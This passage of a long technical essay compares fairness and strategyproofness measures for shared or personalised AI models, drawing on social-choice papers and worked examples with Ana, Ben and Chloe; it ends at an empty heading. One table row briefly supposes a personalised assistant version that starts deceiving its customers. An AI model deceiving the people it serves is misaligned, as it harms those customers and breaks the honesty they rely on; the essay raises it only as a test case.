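With separate shares, a harm ratio of 1 guarantees envy-freeness, but envy-freeness guarantees a harm ratio of 1 only when there are two people. Suppose a developer has three batches of labels for personalised versions. Ana, Ben and Chloe can all use the first batch, Ben and Chloe can use the second, and only Chloe can use the third. A whole batch is worth 1 to anyone who can use it. Splitting the first batch equally and giving the second to Ben and the third to Chloe is envy-free, and leaves Ana with 1/3 and Chloe with 4/3. But if Ana had the whole first batch and Chloe had the other two, Ana would have 1 and Chloe 2, and only Ben would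 be worse off. Half of Ana's new satisfaction is 1.5 times what she has now, so the envy-free division has a harm ratio of 1.5. With $n$ people, the harm ratio of an envy-free division can be as high as $n/2$.

The test has a weakness when every alternative hurts several people. Suppose one possible model gives Ana and Ben a satisfaction of 1 each and Chloe 0, and the only other gives Ana and Ben 0.1 each and Chloe 1. Switching from the first model to the second would hurt both Ana and Ben, so the first has a harm ratio of 1 even though Chloe gets nothing from it.

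Ebadian and colleagues therefore define a group harm ratio, under which a group $S$ can propose an alternative that hurts another group $T$. It replaces the factor of ½ with $|S|/|S\cup T|$, so proposals that hurt more people must bring larger gains. A group harm ratio of 1 implies that the outcome is in the core and has an individual harm ratio of 1. Neither model achieves a group harm ratio of 1. Chloe can object to the first because a third of 1 is more than 0, and Ana and Ben can object to the second because two thirds of 1 is more than 0.1. A mixture that uses the first model 63% of the time does achieve it.

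### Why the product rule works

That 63% comes from maximising the product of the three people's satisfaction, which is the same as maximising the geometric mean, the power mean with exponent zero. Ebadian and colleagues prove that this rule gives a group harm ratio of 1 whenever the set of feasible satisfaction levels is compact and upper convex. Compactness ensures that a highest product exists. Upper convexity means that if you take a weighted average of each person's satisfaction under two feasible outcomes, some feasible outcome gives everyone at least that much.

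To see why the theorem holds for individuals, suppose that $o$ has the highest product and the developer mixes in a little of an alternative $o'$. The product can't rise, so people's percentage gains and losses can't add up to more than zero. This means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{u_i(o')}{u_i(o)}\ \le\ 1$$

If Ana could more than double her satisfaction while only Ben lost, her ratio would be above 2, Ben's would be at least 0, and the other $n-2$ people's would each be at least 1. The ratios would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible. The factor of two comes from the two people involved, one who gains and one who loses.

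A policy that randomises over replies meets the convexity condition. If a model follows one policy with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, each person's expected satisfaction is the weighted average of what they would expect under the two policies. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can't mix policies this way. The guarantee also covers only average satisfaction, which matters to someone who asks hundreds of questions but may be little comfort to someone who asks one important question and gets a reply meant for somebody else.

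When each person likes only one style, the harm ratio is easy to check. If only person $j$ loses, person $i$ can gain at most all of $j$'s probability, so the harm ratio is the largest value of $(p_i+p_j)/(2p_i)$ over all pairs.

| Rule | Probability of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's styles | Their satisfaction | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Unlimited |
| Product | 33.3% each | 0.333, 0.333, 0.083 | 1 |
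| Maximin | 16.7%, 16.7%, 66.7% | 0.167 each | 2.5 |

Under maximin, Ana could go from 16.7% to 83.3% by taking Chloe's share. Half of 83.3% is 2.5 times what she has. Under the product rule, she could go from 33.3% to 66.7%, exactly double. Chloe's satisfaction could also double, from 0.083 to 0.167. Her 0.25 has no effect on the product rule because it multiplies every possible product by the same number. The product rule therefore gives no one a larger share for wanting polished prose, but it also gives Chloe nothing extra if her figure is low because the model is bad at her language.

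### Splitting the cost of shared improvements

The product rule is also a kind of equal budget. Suppose the model could use a fourth, plain style that gives Ana and Ben 0.9 each and Chloe nothing. Under the product rule, the model would use the plain style two thirds of the time and Chloe's style one third of the time. Ana and Ben would each get 0.6, up from 0.333, and Chloe would lose nothing.

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, explain such results by treating the outcome as the sum of individual contributions. Here each person controls a third of the probability. Ana and Ben both assign theirs to the plain style, and each benefits from the other's contribution. Brandl and colleagues prove that the product rule's outcome can always be divided this way, with each person contributing only to options that have some value for them. They study money for public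 projects, but dividing a fixed budget is mathematically equivalent to dividing probability.

Many improvements to a shared model can't be divided, though. A developer either buys a collection of texts in Chloe's language or doesn't. The Method of Equal Shares, a voting rule for city budgets, handles such projects. It gives everyone an equal share of the budget, and a project's supporters split its cost as equally as their remaining money allows. At each step, it funds the project with the most votes among those its supporters can still afford. Supporters with no money left aren't counted, and those who can pay only part of an equal share of the cost count as a fraction of a vote.

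An online guide, *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, works through an example with 11 voters and €1,100, so each voter has €100.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | Funded; seven people pay €100 each |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | Rejected; its supporters spent everything on the bike path |
| Park | €250 | 5 | Rejected; its supporters have only €200 left |
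| Playground | €200 | 4 | Funded; four people pay €50 each |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 | Funded; three people pay €33.33 each |

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes. Here that would mean the bike path and the gym, leaving four people with nothing. Under Equal Shares, speakers of a neglected language could likewise pool their shares to buy training texts, if their combined shares covered the price.

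The product rule's close relatives don't work as well here, because they ignore prices. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes a town with 90,000 residents and $90,000. The 60,000 people on the left side want three projects that cost $20,000 each, and the 30,000 on the right side want one project that costs more than their $30,000 share. The town can afford either all three left-side projects or two of them and the right-side project. A well-known rule that resembles the product rule chooses the mixed option, although the left side's share would pay for all three of its projects. If every project cost $30,000, the votes and the affordable combinations would be the same, but the mixed option would be proportional. A rule that uses only satisfaction and the set of affordable combinations must give the same result in both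 cases.

According to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024), Equal Shares spends only 45% of the budget on average in real elections, so cities usually rerun it with larger imaginary budgets until the total cost exceeds the real one. The version for graded ratings, by Peters and colleagues, also brings back satisfaction, because people pay in proportion to how much they value a project. If Chloe's ratings are a quarter of Ana's, she pays a quarter as much for anything they both want and has more left for her own projects. Yes-or-no votes avoid this second problem.

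Equal Shares doesn't always find an outcome in the core either. For years nobody knew whether one always exists, even when all projects cost the same and people only approve or disapprove of them. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it does and gave an efficient method for finding it. Their solution comes with a set of payments that meets three conditions:

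- Everyone keeps a reserve at least as large as their payment for any single project.
- The supporters of any rejected project have less in reserve, taken together, than it costs.
- No funded project collects more than it costs.

Suppose every member of a group prefers the same alternative set of projects. We can value each project in that set at what the members now pay for it, or at their reserves if it is new. Every member would get more projects than before, so these values add up to at least the group's whole budget. They also add up to less than the set costs, so the group can't afford it. Equal Shares can fail because it lets people spend everything, leaving no reserve.

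### What recent alignment methods guarantee

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the product rule to text. Each person has a language model that represents their views. Their satisfaction with a statement is the probability that this model would write it. The method lists all possible statements and finds the lottery over them with the highest product of satisfactions, which is in the core. In a small test with three choices at each of four steps, no group could improve on this lottery, but groups could improve on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the highest total satisfaction. Listing every statement is impractical for text of normal length. When people need a single statement, Blair and Larson use maximin on the logarithms of the probabilities, so a person whose model gives every statement a low probability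 can dominate the result.

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, divide probability without measuring how satisfied people are. They give each of $n$ people $1/n$ of the probability and put it only on that person's favourite options. If satisfaction is never negative, everyone can expect at least $1/n$ of the most satisfaction they could get. Because the plain style is nobody's favourite, this rule wouldn't use it, and Ana and Ben would stay at 0.333 when they could have had 0.6 without making Chloe worse off. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think a good second choice can't replace an equal say. In their example, one child in a car always gets the second-best seat while another alternates between the best and the worst. Their argument is convincing for decisions where people want a voice, but it seems too strict for the style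 of a chatbot's replies.

Finding people's favourites is harder if the developer has only pooled comparisons. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the policy to give each option a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Without a drift penalty, RLHF gives all the probability to one option even if the population is split 51 to 49. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons, does the same.

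Exact proportionality is impossible with pooled comparisons, because populations with different first choices can produce the same data. But the data do limit how many people can rank each option first. If 30% of people prefer option B to option A, at most 30% can rank B first. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to its lowest such limit. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, 20% rank B first and 20% rank C first, and each group splits evenly over its second choice. The lowest limits are 70%, 30% and 30%, so the policy chooses A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each, whereas RLHF and NLHF would always choose A.

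In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, which is a probability equal to the fraction of people who ranked it first. RLHF gave no probability to at least one film that someone ranked first. However, RLHF's choices beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, against 60% for the proportional method. The proportional method did less well with language models. The worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share in a test about favourite colours, and 14% in a test about the level of expertise in answers, barely above the 13% for a standard training method.

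*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that one model can reproduce the average effect of choosing a person at random and answering as that person would want, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The paper assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the replies, and measures it relative to choosing between two replies by coin toss. On this scale, replies that suit other people can leave Chloe below zero, so an equal chance of being chosen no longer guarantees her a third of her maximum satisfaction. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, this method left some people worse off than the coin toss would have.

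The developer can instead maximise total satisfaction while guaranteeing each person a minimum. The minimum could be zero, or it could limit each person's loss to a fraction of their best possible outcome. Setting the same minimum for everyone and making it as high as possible gives maximin. In the chatbot data, higher minimums lowered average satisfaction, and most of the drop came from a few people whose minimums were hard to meet. They are in the same position as Chloe under maximin.

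Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the strongest guarantee, but for a model that isn't fully shared. It knows which groups each user belongs to and can use different probabilities for different groups, which may overlap. The researchers compare each group's average satisfaction with what it would get from the best single lottery for that group. With enough data, and if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the best lottery is better by at most a factor of

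$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the option they like more. At $\beta=1$, every group gets at least 92% of its best, and at $\beta=4$ at least 48%. No method can guarantee more in the worst case. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the factor for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. A fully shared model couldn't offer Ana, Ben and Chloe anything similar, because the probabilities of their three styles add up to one and somebody must get a third or less of their best.

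These methods differ in how much they need to know about satisfaction, and so in whether Chloe's 0.25 affects what she gets.

| Method | What it uses | Does Chloe's 0.25 matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Blair and Larson, lottery | Probability of each statement under a person's own model | No, it cancels in the product |
| Blair and Larson, single statement | Logarithm of that probability | Yes, because of maximin |
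| Caiata and colleagues | Each person's favourite options | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Which of two options people prefer | Only if weak preferences make her choices inconsistent |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, random person | Which reply each person prefers | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, minimums | Satisfaction as a weighted sum of features | Yes, in the total and in some minimums |
| Brodkey and colleagues | One comparison per person and the groups each person belongs to; satisfaction appears only in the guarantee | Only if weak preferences make her choices inconsistent, which the guarantee assumes |

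## Testing each measure against false reports

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting their preferences falsely, whatever other people report. Maximin is far from strategyproof, since Chloe could double her satisfaction by giving low ratings. The replacement measures are mostly unaffected by low ratings, but people can lie about other things.

### One liar under existing methods

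Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people can lie in subtler ways than by giving a low rating. Suppose a model must choose between two replies. Reply A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for humour, and B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for humour. Ana cares only about detail, and Ben's satisfaction is the average of the two scores.

| | Ana's true satisfaction | Ana's false report | Ben's satisfaction |
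|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reply B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, maximin picks A, because the lower of the two satisfaction scores is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B. If Ana falsely claims to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, her reported satisfaction with A falls to 0, and maximin picks B, which she prefers. If Ben cared only about humour, the same lie would also work under the plain average.

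Under the average, one person's false report can greatly reduce total satisfaction while barely benefiting that person. In the worst case, everyone except Ana mildly prefers reply A, which gives her no satisfaction. Reply B gives her a little satisfaction and the others none, but it has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about, such as ornate formatting. Ana falsely reports that she cares about this feature as strongly as the method allows. Her report outweighs everyone else's mild preferences combined, so the model switches to B, and total satisfaction falls from near its maximum to almost nothing.

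### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the highest possible total satisfaction in the worst case, or 1% with 100 labellers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. The theorem shows that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, is strategyproof, and can elect at least three different candidates, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite.

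Any election becomes a training problem if each candidate is treated as a reply and each voter as a labeller who gets a satisfaction of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost 0 from the rest. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one labeller or never use more than two replies. Suppose it follows Ana, who ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, for a total satisfaction of about 1, when B would have given nearly $k$, the number of labellers. A method that never uses more than two replies does even worse when nobody likes either of them.

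Choosing at random doesn't help. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice. Dictators never pick the shared second choice, and if there are many candidates, the two-candidate rules rarely do either. The total is again about 1, though nearly $k$ was possible.

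These results allow people to have any preferences. If satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, more strategyproof rules exist. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a developer can use one such rule by holding a separate vote on each choice between two replies that the system will face. Nobody can exaggerate, because a vote records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. A special case of this rule is to answer each question as a randomly chosen person would want.

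Suppose a few people feel strongly and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking people at random, which ignores the strength of preferences, can then achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, random picking lost only a limited fraction of that total, because preferences were rarely so lopsided.

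Under every strategyproof rule, each person in effect faces a menu of outcomes that depends only on what other people report, and the rule picks that person's favourite from it. Their own report can change which outcome they get but can't add anything to the menu.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method. It uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much they value each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes each feature's median across labellers and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

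Suppose Ana values humour at 1, Ben at 0.2 and Chloe at −0.5. The median is 0.2, so the model adds humour. If Chloe reports −100, the median is still 0.2, whereas the average would change from positive to negative. She can move the median only by reporting a value above 0.2, which would mean claiming to like humour.

This argument holds only if the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of the rest, so only the sign of each median matters. Real features are often linked. For example, a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. Someone might then gain by lying about one feature to influence another.

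Even when the assumption holds, errors in the estimates can flip a sign and so create a small incentive to lie. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the most that labeller $i$ can gain is

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when that labeller's comparisons say little about some of the ways the model could behave. Collecting four times as many comparisons therefore halves this limit. With honest labellers, average satisfaction falls short of the best possible by at most

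$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The second term grows with the number of labellers. With ten times as many labellers, it stays the same only if each of them supplies a hundred times as many comparisons.

The first term shrinks as the number of labellers grows, because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average. This assumption is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers value humour at 0.1 and 40% value it at −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method adds humour even though this reduces total satisfaction, however many labellers there are. The method follows the majority's preference on every feature, which maximin was supposed to prevent.

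### Equal splits and extra accounts

A fixed equal split of training effort doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so nobody can gain by lying about them. Each person's menu of possible outcomes has only one item.

People can still lie about how many of them there are. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that research on manipulation has focused on false votes, although people can also influence who counts, how a system measures their values and how it combines them. If Chloe registers a second account, each of the four accounts gets 25 units, so she has 50 to Ana's and Ben's 25 each if she can use both allowances on one version. Equal budgets have the same weakness. A developer can prevent this by checking that every account belongs to a different person, which doesn't require knowing what anyone wants.

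### Lying in an equal-budget market

A market has to respond to what people want, so it gives them something to lie about. In the example with one unit of labels and one unit of compute, Ana values them at 0.75 and 0.25, and Ben at 0.25 and 0.75. Honest reports give each of them a satisfaction of 0.75. Now suppose that Ana reports 0.3 for labels and 0.7 for compute:

1. The market clears when labels cost 0.6 credits and compute costs 1.4. At these prices, Ana appears to be indifferent between the two goods, while Ben wants only compute.
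2. Ana buys all the labels for 0.6 credits and spends the other 0.4 on 0.29 units of compute.
3. Ben's credit buys only 0.71 units of compute.

Ana's true satisfaction rises from 0.75 to about 0.82, and Ben's falls to about 0.54. She gains because nobody else is bidding for the labels, so she can lower their price by pretending not to want them much. *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) gives another example with two buyers and two goods. In a Fisher market, people have fixed budgets and no other use for the money.

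Ben still doesn't envy Ana, whose bundle would give him only 0.46. An honest person in an equal-budget market never envies anyone, even if everyone else is lying, which limits what Ana can take. Her best lie gives her just under 0.83 and leaves Ben with just over 0.5. If he had less than 0.5, he would prefer her bundle. Under maximin, by contrast, Chloe's lie left Ana and Ben with half of what an equal split would have given them.

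The lie is also risky, because it works only if Ana knows roughly what Ben will report. If Ben values labels at 0.4 and compute at 0.6, then Ana's false report gives compute more weight than he does. She ends up buying 0.83 units of compute and no labels, so her satisfaction is 0.21 instead of the 0.75 she would have had by reporting honestly.

Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, reports that a single liar in a Fisher market can at most double their satisfaction if it is a weighted sum of the goods they buy, as it is here. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) proves that if everyone lies to their own best advantage, the geometric mean of people's true satisfaction is still at least half of its maximum.

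Polak also shows that gains from lying can be unlimited if people trade goods they bring to the market, because a lie can then change the value of those goods. It would therefore be safer for a developer to give out credits than labels that people can trade.

A developer can remove the incentive to lie by discarding some of the resources. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) studies the Partial Allocation mechanism, which is strategyproof for goods like these. It starts from the division that maximises the product of satisfactions, which here is the same as the equal-budget market's. It then gives each person only a fraction of their bundle and discards the rest. The more a person's presence reduces everyone else's satisfaction, the smaller the fraction they keep. Ben would have a satisfaction of 1 without Ana and has 0.75 with her, so she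 keeps three quarters of her labels. Her satisfaction is then 0.56, which is still more than the 0.5 she would get from half of each good. If she lies as before, Ben's satisfaction falls to 0.54, so she keeps only 54% of her larger bundle and ends up with 0.44.

### Why larger markets are safer

Ana's lie stops working if someone else wants the same things. With two people who have Ana's values, two who have Ben's, and twice as much of each good, honest reports again give everyone a satisfaction of 0.75. If Ana reports 0.3 and 0.7, the other person with her values buys most of the labels, and Ana's satisfaction falls to 0.39. No other false report would help her either.

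Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proved a much more general result in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). In a large population, honesty is approximately optimal under any envy-free rule that treats people with the same report alike, such as the equal-budget market. This is because one report in a large population hardly affects what the rule gives to each kind of person. Someone who pretends to be another kind of person therefore gets what that kind gets, and envy-freeness means they wouldn't prefer it.

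Besides a large number of users, their result requires a fixed list of possible preferences, each with some chance of occurring, so that every kind of person becomes numerous as the population grows. People must also be unsure exactly what others will report, and expect those reports to be independent of each other. A chatbot with a million users may meet these conditions for common goods such as faster answers, but Chloe may be the only person bidding for annotators who speak her language. She could then push their price down, as Ana did with labels.

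### Lying about a shared model

If everyone shares one model, the product rule can reward a lie about the zero point. Suppose the satisfaction of Ana, Ben and Chloe equals the probability that the model uses each person's own style. Chloe falsely subtracts 0.25 from all her figures, so the developer maximises

$$p_A\,p_B\,(p_C-0.25)$$

The three factors always add up to 0.75, so their product is highest when each is 0.25. The probability of Chloe's style therefore rises from one third to one half, while Ana's and Ben's each fall to one quarter.

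Subtracting each person's lowest possible figure first, as Ebadian and colleagues suggest, removes this gain. Chloe's figure is lowest, at −0.25, when the model never uses her style, so subtracting it gives $p_C$ again. With this correction, honest people always get at least their proportional share, because the product rule guarantees that share for any set of reports.

But the correction doesn't stop people from pretending to dislike something that others will support anyway. Suppose the model can also use the plain style that gives Ana and Ben 0.9 each. With honest reports, the model uses it two thirds of the time, and Ana and Ben each get a satisfaction of 0.6. Ana now claims that the plain style is worth only 0.2 to her. The model then uses the plain style 42% of the time and Ana's own style 25% of the time, and Chloe's share doesn't change. Ana's true satisfaction rises to 0.625, while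 Ben's falls to 0.375.

Kim and colleagues' method, which uses only pooled comparisons, has a similar weakness. They argue that people should always report their true first choice, but a group may gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank A first and 20% each rank B and C first. If all of B's supporters claim to prefer A to C, when they are actually evenly split between the two, the probability of C falls and the probability of B rises from 23% to 25%. Kim and colleagues give up strict strategyproofness and instead prove a limit on such gains.

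### Free-riding on popular projects

Equal Shares also rewards people who hide their support for something popular. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a budget of 1. Project X costs 1.5 and all three want it. Project Y costs 1 and only Chloe wants it.

| | Who pays for X | What Chloe has left | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe is honest | All three pay 0.5 | 0.5 | X |
| Chloe hides her support for X | Ana and Ben pay 0.75 each | 1 | X and Y |

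If Chloe lies, she gets both projects, and Ana and Ben pay for X, which all three use. She needs to lie only because the rule leaves half of the total budget unspent when she is honest. If she is honest and the developer reruns the rule with imaginary budgets of 1.5 each, she can afford Y after paying her share of X, and the two projects together still cost less than the real total budget.

Spending the leftovers doesn't always solve the problem. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with no leftovers. Five people choose three of four equally expensive projects. Three people want A, B and C, and two want A, B and D. Proportional Approval Voting, which gives each person 1 point for the first chosen project they like, ½ for the second and ⅓ for the third, picks A, B and C. If one of D's supporters falsely claims to want only D, the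 rule picks A, B and D. That person then gets all three projects they like, and the three people who wanted C lose it.

Peters proves that no rule of this kind can be both proportional and strategyproof, even with very weak versions of both. The proportionality condition covers only groups that are large enough to deserve one project and whose members all want the same single project, which nobody else wants. The strategyproofness condition rules out only lies in which people hide some of the projects they like and still get every liked project that honesty would have got them, plus another one. The proof also assumes that the rule never picks a project nobody wants. Peters translated the conditions into logical formulas, had a computer show that no rule satisfies them all in a small case, and then extended the result to larger cases by hand.

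Voting rules differ in how much resistance to false reports they give up to represent minorities. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), the most manipulable rules are those that give small groups more than their proportional share. Picking the projects with the most votes is strategyproof, but it can leave a large minority with nothing.

The same thing happens when people make several decisions together. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) studied two large families of rules, including maximin and Proportional Approval Voting, and found that people can free-ride under every rule in them except the one that maximises total satisfaction. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all want a chatbot to accept voice input, but each wants a different default style. Under maximin, a tie-break might choose Ana's style. If Chloe pretends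 to oppose voice input, then voice input with anyone else's style appears to give her nothing, so maximin chooses voice input with her style.

Free-riding is harder than it looks in these small examples. When a rule makes all the decisions together, working out whether a lie would succeed can take an impractical amount of computation, even for someone who knows the winner of the decision they plan to lie about. When a rule makes them one after another, a free-rider gains weight in the next decision, but if that changes the result, everyone's weight in later decisions changes too, and the free-rider may end up worse off. In simulations by Lackner and colleagues, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of ending up worse off was significant. To be sure of the outcome, a free-rider also has to know everyone's preferences on all the decisions, which users of a chatbot would rarely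 know.

### Pretending to envy someone

Whether a stakeholder gains by faking envy depends on how the developer responds. Suppose half of the improvement made for Ana carries over to Chloe, so that Chloe has no real envy as long as she gets at least 20 of the 100 units. If she claims that Ana's version suits her as well as it suits Ana, a developer who moves effort to remove the apparent envy will give her 33.3 units.

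The developer could instead let Chloe switch to Ana's version. Copying software costs little, so Ana needn't lose anything. If Chloe was lying, she now has a version she likes less than her old one. She is choosing among versions that already exist, so she does best by reporting her preferences honestly. However, switching doesn't help Chloe in the case where Ana's version can't handle her language.

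Lying is also harder when an audit relies on behaviour. In the recommender audit that Do and colleagues proposed, Chloe would have to click on recommendations she doesn't want and ignore ones she wants. The recommender would learn from her false clicks and serve her worse. The audit needs only 41 users even on a huge platform, so she would have to keep this up all the time for a tiny chance of being sampled. This last protection disappears in a small group where the auditor checks everyone.

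### Pretending to be unable

A capability measure doesn't use ratings, but Chloe can still fail tests on purpose. Suppose her version works as well as Ana's and Ben's, and the developer measures capability by how many of 100 tasks each person completes. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the same settings as before, she gains from failing tasks as follows.

| What Chloe does | Units for Chloe | Her true success rate | Ana's and Ben's success rate |
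|---|---|---|---|
| Tries at every task | 33.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Deliberately fails half the tasks she could complete | 50 | 71% | 50% |
| Deliberately fails nine in ten | 83.3 | 91% | 29% |

These gains are as serious as the gains from giving low ratings under maximin. Tests can prove that someone is able to do a task, but not that they are unable to. The developer can look for people who do much worse in tests than in ordinary use, though a determined liar could also hide their abilities in ordinary use if they accepted getting less out of the assistant.

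Extra help is safer when it is based on causes that the developer can check. Polak notes that people can misreport preferences more easily than physical goods, which others can inspect. The developer can also inspect the amount of training text in a language. Chloe can't change that amount, but if she is bilingual, she can falsely claim to need one of her languages.

The form of the help can discourage false reports. Suppose Chloe is bilingual and gets a satisfaction of 1 per unit from an English version and 0.25 per unit from a version in her other language. If she reports honestly, she gets 33.3 units and a satisfaction of 33.3. If the insurance scheme gives her credits that she can spend on anything, she can claim to need the other language and get 50 units for her English version, for a satisfaction of 50. If she must spend all 50 units on the other language, her satisfaction is only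 12.5, so she has no reason to lie. Someone who really needs that language loses nothing from the restriction.

### Lobbying over the list of goals

People can also influence a capability measure without saying anything false. Suppose Chloe persuades the developer to add 100 tasks that her version can't do at all, but that Ana's and Ben's versions handle just as well as they handle the original ones. Ana's and Ben's effective numbers of goals double, while Chloe's stays the same. The formula then gives Chloe 41.4 units and the others 29.3 each, although nobody's abilities have changed.

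Baum treats such choices as part of measurement, which designers can bias, for example by asking loaded questions. Lobbying is not always wrong, since Chloe may be correcting a serious omission if the new tasks involve dealing with doctors in her language. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's combined values, because those values are what people are trying to influence.

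Without settling that question, the developer can still take some precautions, such as publishing the list with reasons for each task, finalising the list before measuring anyone's success, and drawing the test tasks at random from a larger pool. Organised groups would still have an advantage in shaping the pool. An equal budget gives them less to lobby over, although they could still argue about which resources are auctioned.

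### Ranking the measures

The table lists the measures from hardest to easiest to game. It assumes that the developer has checked people's identities, since extra accounts would undermine most of the measures.

| Measure | What a liar must fake | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | Nothing about preferences affects it | Amounts of effort |
| Envy test, with a switch as the remedy | A preference for another version | Whether the person keeps that version |
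| Equal budgets | Priorities among resources | Whether several people are bidding for each resource |
| Extra help for a scarce language | A need for that language | The amount of data, and whether the person uses the language |
| Product rule, with minimums subtracted | Indifference to a style that others support | Whether the person's later choices match the report |
| Equal Shares | Indifference to a popular project | Whether the person later uses the project |
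| Capability tests | Inability | Whether results match ordinary use |
| Maximin over satisfaction | Dissatisfaction | Very little |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. Free-riding under Equal Shares is harder to detect than a false claim about language, but it requires guessing what other people will support. I place capability tests near the bottom because a person can gain a lot by failing a task on purpose, without knowing anything about the other people.

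## Finding out what each measure cannot express

A fixed equal split is the hardest measure to game because it ignores people's preferences, which also means nobody can use it to tell the developer what they want. A measure's expressiveness is how much of what stakeholders care about can affect the outcome. To find out what a measure leaves out, we can change one thing that matters to Ana, keep everything else the same, and see whether the measure of how well she is treated changes.

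| What changes | Satisfaction | Resources | Capability count | Envy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets less out of the same share | Falls | No change | Falls only if she can do less | Fails only if she now prefers another version |
| Ana loses interest in everything her version can do | Falls | No change | No change | Fails only if she now prefers another version |
| All versions become equally worse at the same cost | Falls | No change | Falls | No change |
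| Ben's version starts deceiving his customers | Falls, if Ana rates the whole system | No change | Barely changes | No change |

### What a count of resources leaves out

Suppose the developer gives Ana all the compute and Ben all the labels, the reverse of what they want. With the values from the earlier auction, each has a satisfaction of 0.25, and each would have 0.75 after a swap. A measure based only on the sizes of the shares can't detect this mistake, because both divisions contain the same two shares. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that no ranking of divisions can treat reshuffled shares as equally good and also respect unanimous preferences.

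The equal-budget market avoids this mistake, since people choose their own bundles. Ana's bids show that labels are worth three times as much to her as compute, but not whether her bundle makes the assistant excellent or barely usable. Leaving that out keeps Chloe's taste for polished prose from reducing the others' shares, but it also excludes claims that most people would accept, such as that of the user who gets migraines from dense text.

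### Options that nobody wants

Ana's score on a capability measure would be lower if she could do less with her share, but it would not change if she wanted none of the many things she could do.

Suppose the developer tests 100 tasks, and Ana, a translator, cares about only 20 of them. One version of her assistant always succeeds at those 20 and fails at the other 80. Another version does the reverse. The effective number of attainable goals is 20 with the first version and 80 with the second, so Ana's measured power is 2 bits higher with the second version, even though it is useless to her.

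This follows from an axiom of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which lets a person's power depend only on how attainable their possible goals are, not on what those goals are. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately, arguing that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them. Ana, for example, may take up programming next year, and then some of the 80 tasks will matter to her. Their working hypothesis is that a system can be both useful and safe without knowing anyone's actual goals.

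That is a good reason to give some weight to options people don't currently want, but not the same weight as options they do want. The developer could ask Ana which tasks matter to her and weight them accordingly. But the developer would then be spending extra effort on people with expensive tastes again, which a common list of tasks prevents.

### Envy-free versions that serve everyone badly

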